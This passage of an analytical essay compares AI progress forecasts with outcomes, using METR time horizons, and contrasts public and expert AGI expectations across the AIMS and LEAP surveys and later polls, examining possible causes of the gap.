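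People who expected rapid progress have made the opposite mistake. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled seeing a reasonable case for a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025. The horizon of GPT-5, the best model that month, was little more than a quarter of that. A commenter under tdo's post noted that the AI 2027 scenario required a score of 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, by the end of August 2025, and that the best models were at 75%. Another commenter read the scenario's steepest curve as predicting an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. The actual figure was still only an hour and a half in April 2026.

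Cotra's case shows how hard it is to correct for past errors. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a range of about 15 to 40. Within weeks, METR measured a new Claude model at around 12 hours. Cotra decided the guess was much too low and raised it to more than 100 hours. By late November the best public models had reached 27 hours, so the original guess now looks better than the revised one. The comparison is imperfect because METR switched to a harder set of tasks in between, and its estimate for that Claude model had a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours.

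Extending METR's original trend line would also have underestimated progress. A horizon of 50 minutes in March 2025, doubling every seven months, would have reached about six hours in November 2026, less than a quarter of what METR found. Still, the line gave the right direction and rough pace without relying on anyone's opinion of AI, and it was closer than most of the experts' forecasts were on their benchmarks.

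Experts have often underestimated AI progress, but there is only weak evidence that people with early AGI dates deserve more trust. When Epoch AI checked forecasts of AI progress in 2025, those who expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030 had done about as well as everyone else. They tended to predict faster progress on benchmarks, but someone can expect AGI late without expecting slow benchmark progress. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued publicly that AGI is decades away, while Lifland's median was around 2031. Epoch AI attributes much of the difference to their views on how well benchmark scores reflect progress towards AGI, a disagreement that benchmark results cannot settle.

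## What the public expects, and why its expectations diverge

In 2023 the median American adult expected AGI within two years, far sooner than most AI researchers did. That figure comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey by the Sentience Institute, an American research group that studies attitudes to animal and machine minds. In 2025 and 2026 a different sample of Americans, the public members of the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, expected AI to progress more slowly than experts did. The public may have changed its mind in between, but the researchers also asked very different questions.

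### Earlier than the experts, and later

The AIMS dates come from a supplement to the main survey, described in *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023). About 1,100 US adults answered it between May and July 2023. According to the Sentience Institute, the median answers were two years for AGI and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence. Half of the estimates therefore put AGI no later than the middle of 2025, and some people thought it already existed. Metaculus forecasters estimated 2032 that December, and the AI researchers who answered AI Impacts' survey that autumn estimated 2047 for machines that could do every task.

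The institute ran AIMS again in 2025, with another supplement, but Pauketat's *2025 End of Year Summary* (2026) reports no new dates for AGI, and nobody seems to have published any since. The two-year figure is now more than three years old.

For LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute invited about 2,600 people who had put a lot of effort into its earlier studies. It then recruited more Republicans over 50 and more people without a college education. It ended up with 1,400 participants and weighted their answers to match the US population. Most of these medians come from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) and the institute's announcement of the first results. The last row is from spring 2026.

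| Question | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score by 2030 on FrontierMath, problems that might take a mathematics PhD student days | 50% | 75% |
| US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 | 10% | 18% |
| US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars by the end of 2030 | 12% | 20% |
| Sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040 that come from AI-discovered drugs | 15% | 25% |
| Year AI can do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2037 | 2030 |

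The public's median was lower than the experts' in 71% of the early forecasts and higher in 21%, with no clear difference in the rest. The two groups overlap a great deal, though. A randomly chosen expert would predict faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public only about 58% of the time.

The 2037 date is odd given the public's other answers. METR's 80% horizon stood at 1.5 hours in April 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the public's median forecast for the end of the year was three hours, not far below the experts'. If the horizon kept growing at that rate, 1.5 hours in about eight months, it would reach eight hours in early 2029, eight years before the public's date. So the date can't be explained by people assuming linear progress while AI improves exponentially, which is a common explanation for low forecasts. Either people expected progress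 to slow sharply after 2026, or they answered the two questions without comparing them.

The real date will probably be much earlier than 2037. METR's November figure of 27 hours is for 50% success. If the 80% horizon is about a fifth of that, as it was for GPT-5, it is already around five hours, and at the recent pace it would pass eight hours early in 2027. In mathematics, the public's forecast of 50% for 2030 has already proved too low, as has the experts' forecast of 75%. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the best FrontierMath score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026.

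It is harder to say whether the AIMS respondents were right. Their estimate was slightly late if AGI arrived with the first general-purpose language models, but far too early by LEAP's definition.

### The two surveys asked different things

The Sentience Institute deliberately left AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence undefined in its AIMS survey so that it could record what the public understood by the terms, as a baseline for later surveys. LEAP defined AGI at length and asked for specific figures, such as the percentage of taxi rides or the score on a named test. The report on LEAP's spring 2026 survey gives AGI dates for experts and superforecasters but none for the public, so the two surveys have no question in common. A person could have answered "two years" in AIMS and "12% of rides by 2030" in LEAP without contradicting themselves.

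The surveys differed in method and timing as well as in definitions. LEAP showed its participants past figures for many questions, which probably kept their forecasts closer to the present. The median member of the public spent 29 minutes on each LEAP survey. AIMS asked participants for a number of years. In AI Impacts' survey, asking for years produced much earlier dates than asking for probabilities, so the format may have shortened the public's estimates too. AIMS also took place within months of the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, when many people were seeing a fluent chatbot for the first time.

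Murphy and colleagues checked whether careless answers could explain the gap between the public and the experts. They compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had forecast badly, and neither group consistently expected more progress. They also considered whether the experts who agreed to take part were unusually keen on AI. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which worry about advanced AI is common, made up 28% of the experts who answered but 14% of those invited. Reducing their weight to match their share of the invitations did not meaningfully change the results.

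Researchers could easily test the effect of definitions directly by giving half of a sample the bare term "AGI" and the other half a definition, then comparing the dates each group predicts. Nobody seems to have published such a test, so nobody knows how much of the contrast between AIMS and LEAP comes from the missing definitions.

### Undefined terms

There is nevertheless good evidence, some of it in AIMS itself, that people's answers depend heavily on how they interpret the words. Respondents expected AGI three years before human-level AI, which is impossible on the usual definition of AGI. The order makes sense if they took "general" to mean "general-purpose", which would put them close to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig. They also expected human-level AI and superintelligence at the same time, in five years. This suggests that many did not distinguish the two, though they may also have chosen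 a round number because they were guessing.

People mean different things by "AI". Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (June 2026) asked 5,119 US adults in February what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer, but only 29% gave it. Another 8% thought of robots and science fiction such as *The Terminator*, 7% of images and videos, 6% of generative AI or language models, and 3% of search engines. Someone who pictures the Terminator and someone who pictures ChatGPT may give very different dates for human-level AI even if they agree about how robots and chatbots will develop.

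In a YouGov poll of 1,110 US adult citizens, taken from 16 to 20 July 2026, answers varied considerably depending on the ability in question.

| Compared with people, AI is | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| At thinking (against the average person) | 33% | 29% |
| At questions that need factual knowledge | 44% | 18% |
| At questions that need complex reasoning | 33% | 28% |
| At questions that need creativity | 25% | 37% |

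Another 25% thought AI and the average person were about equal at thinking. With the 33% who thought AI was better, that makes 58% who believed AI at least matched the average person. This is fairly safely a majority, since the margin of error is about four points. Most Americans therefore seem to accept something like the already-here view if the bar is matching a typical adult, though YouGov asked about AI in general, not chatbots.

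However, the details of the poll make it hard to take "thinking" at face value. AI led the average toddler by 45 points, which would mean 72.5% to 27.5% if everyone had answered either "better" or "worse". Any other answers would lower both figures, so more than a quarter of Americans did not say that AI thinks better than a toddler. Hardly any of them can believe that a toddler would beat a chatbot in an exam. Some were presumably unsure, and others probably believe that a program, unlike a toddler, doesn't think, however good its answers are.

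The answers also reflected what respondents thought of other people. Respondents put AI ahead of the average person by four points, but ahead of Democrats by 13 and Republicans by 15, mostly because each party's supporters had a low opinion of the other's. AI led Donald Trump by 52% to 19% and Joe Biden by 51% to 17%. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson was the only one of 14 individuals whom more respondents rated above AI than below it. The respondents themselves were among the other 13, so more of them rated AI's thinking above their own than below it.

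People also tend to give more dramatic answers to broad questions than to narrow ones. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University telephone survey of 1,397 US adults in March, found that 70% expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, but only 30% of those in work were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. Both answers can be reasonable, since a labour market can shrink while most people keep their jobs. Still, the pattern resembles the one in the forecasts, where the answer about AGI in the abstract was striking but those about taxis and working hours were modest.

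The same poll gives a rough check on what the AIMS respondents meant. Fifty-one percent of adults said that AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% about as fast, and 8% more slowly. If most Americans in 2023 had expected a machine that could do nearly any professional's job within two years, far more than 8% should have said in March 2026 that AI was developing more slowly than expected. Most likely, they had expected something less capable. However, people often misremember what they used to expect, and the two polls questioned different people.

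### How often people use chatbots

YouGov found that people who use AI a lot were more likely than those who rarely or never use it to rate AI above humans on factual questions, complex reasoning and creativity. Frequency of use is therefore one of the few proposed causes with direct survey evidence, but the evidence is only a correlation. People who use a chatbot every day see more of what it can do, but those who already think highly of chatbots also have more reason to use one. Politics may also play a part, because Republicans were more likely than Democrats both to use AI and to rate it above most of the people on YouGov's list.

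Many people have little experience to judge from. Pew found that 51% of adults did not use chatbots, and that only 18% were very or extremely confident in using them. In Quinnipiac's poll, 27% said they had never used AI tools, but the 51% and 27% figures can both be right because "AI tools" covers more than chatbots. Quinnipiac had also just read respondents a list of eight uses, which included creating images and analysing data.

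Wider use of AI does not seem to have changed the public's long-term expectations much. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026. Over roughly the same period, the LEAP public's average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 rose only from 7.18 to 7.25 on a ten-level scale, less than the experts' average did. However, Quinnipiac and LEAP surveyed different people, and the LEAP participants, who regularly do online studies, may have been using AI already.

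### Free chatbots and the strongest models

A related explanation is that most people judge AI by free or older products, while experts have the strongest models in mind. There is some evidence that the public seldom used the best models available. Most of the recent progress in mathematics and programming had come from reasoning models, but in August 2025 Sam Altman said that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users had been using them on a given day before the release of GPT-5. He said the share had since risen to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers.

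That shows a difference in what people used, but no poll seems to have compared the expectations of people who use different models. The explanation plausibly fits the LEAP results, because someone who has seen only a weak chatbot has less reason to expect 75% on a very hard mathematics test. It fits the AIMS results poorly, because those respondents had seen only the chatbots of 2023 but gave much earlier dates. Even paying subscribers have an incomplete picture of what AI can do, since OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from an internal model.

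### Reading a mind into fluent text

The ELIZA effect, the tendency to attribute human understanding to computer programs, could make people think human-level AI is closer than it is. Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months and knew it was a program, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Today's chatbots are much better at conversation than ELIZA was, which could make the effect stronger.

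Surveys confirm that many people see signs of a mind in current AI. The Sentience Institute's *Public opinion on AI safety* reports that in 2023, 20% of US adults thought some AI was already sentient and 10% thought ChatGPT was. The psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming surveyed 300 Americans that summer and found that two-thirds gave ChatGPT at least some chance of having experiences. Frequent users tended to give it a higher chance. The difference between heavy and light users in YouGov's poll might therefore come partly from familiarity with how chatbots talk, and not only from better knowledge of what they can do.

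But sentience is not ability, and nobody has shown that people who attribute a mind to chatbots also expect AGI sooner. Belief in AI sentience is unlikely to explain most of the AIMS result. Even if the 20% who thought some AI was sentient had also given the earliest 20% of AGI dates, removing them would move the median only to the original 60th percentile. Unless the dates jumped sharply around that point, most of the remaining respondents would still expect AGI soon.

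### Memorable errors

Mistakes could have the opposite effect. A chatbot that invents a court case or miscounts the letters in a word makes a better story than one that correctly explains a tax form, and people who remember the story may underrate the technology. Experiments support part of this idea. In studies published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let people watch a statistical model and a human make forecasts. People who had seen the model make errors were less willing to rely on it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human.

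Those experiments concerned simple forecasting models and which forecaster to rely on, not how soon AI would reach some level. The 2026 polls give mixed support to the idea that memorable errors hold down the public's forecasts. Only 21% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, about the same as a year earlier. People hear about invented facts more than any other AI error, so these should do the most damage to AI's reputation for factual knowledge. Yet factual knowledge is where YouGov's respondents rated AI highest against people. Perhaps they thought that AI was unreliable and that other people were worse. In any case, low trust did not stop them from rating AI above humans, and the effect of memorable errors on the public's forecasts remains a guess.

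### Company claims and the money behind them

Companies have an incentive to say that AGI is near or already here, because the prospect attracts investors, customers and staff. The term also mattered in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, which began investing in the company in 2019. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had been reached, so a declaration could have cut off OpenAI's largest investor from its most valuable product. In December 2024 *The Information* reported that the two companies had agreed the year before to define AGI as a system able to generate the maximum profits that OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

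That definition has almost nothing to do with any of the four bars. A chatbot could match people in every conversation and still fail it because a competitor sold the same thing more cheaply. Under terms the companies announced in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models would last until 2032, even after AGI, but its share of OpenAI's revenue would continue only until the panel confirmed AGI. OpenAI would therefore benefit from an early verdict, while a delay would favor Microsoft, which is presumably why neither was to make the decision alone.

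The contract is good evidence that AGI claims can be worth a great deal of money, but not that they shape what the public believes. LEAP suggests that they have had little effect on concrete forecasts. Company leaders had predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, and Elon Musk had agreed in August 2025 with a post saying that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030. If the public had taken its expectations from them, it should have predicted faster progress than the experts did, but it mostly predicted slower progress. The AIMS respondents gave their short dates in mid-2023, before most of the leaders' boldest predictions. The money may make people discount what companies say, but that is also a guess.

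Completely discounting company leaders' forecasts would have been a mistake over the past 18 months. Todd found that company leaders were mostly the only group he scored that had been too optimistic, and only slightly. Someone who assumed that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well. The public and the superforecasters expected much slower progress than occurred. Todd's comparison covers measures such as test scores and revenue. The result favors his own view, since he argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he also counts several of his own forecasts as too slow. Musk predicted in December 2024 that AI would probably surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, and hardly anyone thinks it did.

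### News coverage

News coverage is the explanation with the least direct evidence, although the timing fits. By the time of the AIMS supplement, ChatGPT had become one of the fastest-growing products ever, tens of thousands of people had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and leading researchers had publicly warned of human extinction. Someone who had heard all this within a few months might well say that AGI was two years away. The Sentience Institute lists science fiction and mass media among the influences on public opinion about AI, but it does so to explain people's worry about AI rather than their AGI timelines.

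News coverage also leaves out the conditions that define what is being forecast. Readers who see "AGI by 2027" in a headline seldom learn that the forecast concerned a pronoun puzzle and an Atari game. Expectations could easily vary from poll to poll depending on which headlines people had seen, but nobody seems to have tested this by showing people different reports and then asking when they expect AGI.

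The polls do show that people have heard much more about AI. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults who had heard or read a lot about it rose from 26% in 2022 to 48% in 2026, though the question's wording changed slightly in the last year. The share who had heard or read a lot about chatbots rose from 28% in August 2024 to 44% in February 2026. The LEAP public's long-term forecast barely moved in the last nine months or so of that period. Either the coverage had little effect on the forecast, or people who take half-hour surveys about AI had already heard most of the news.
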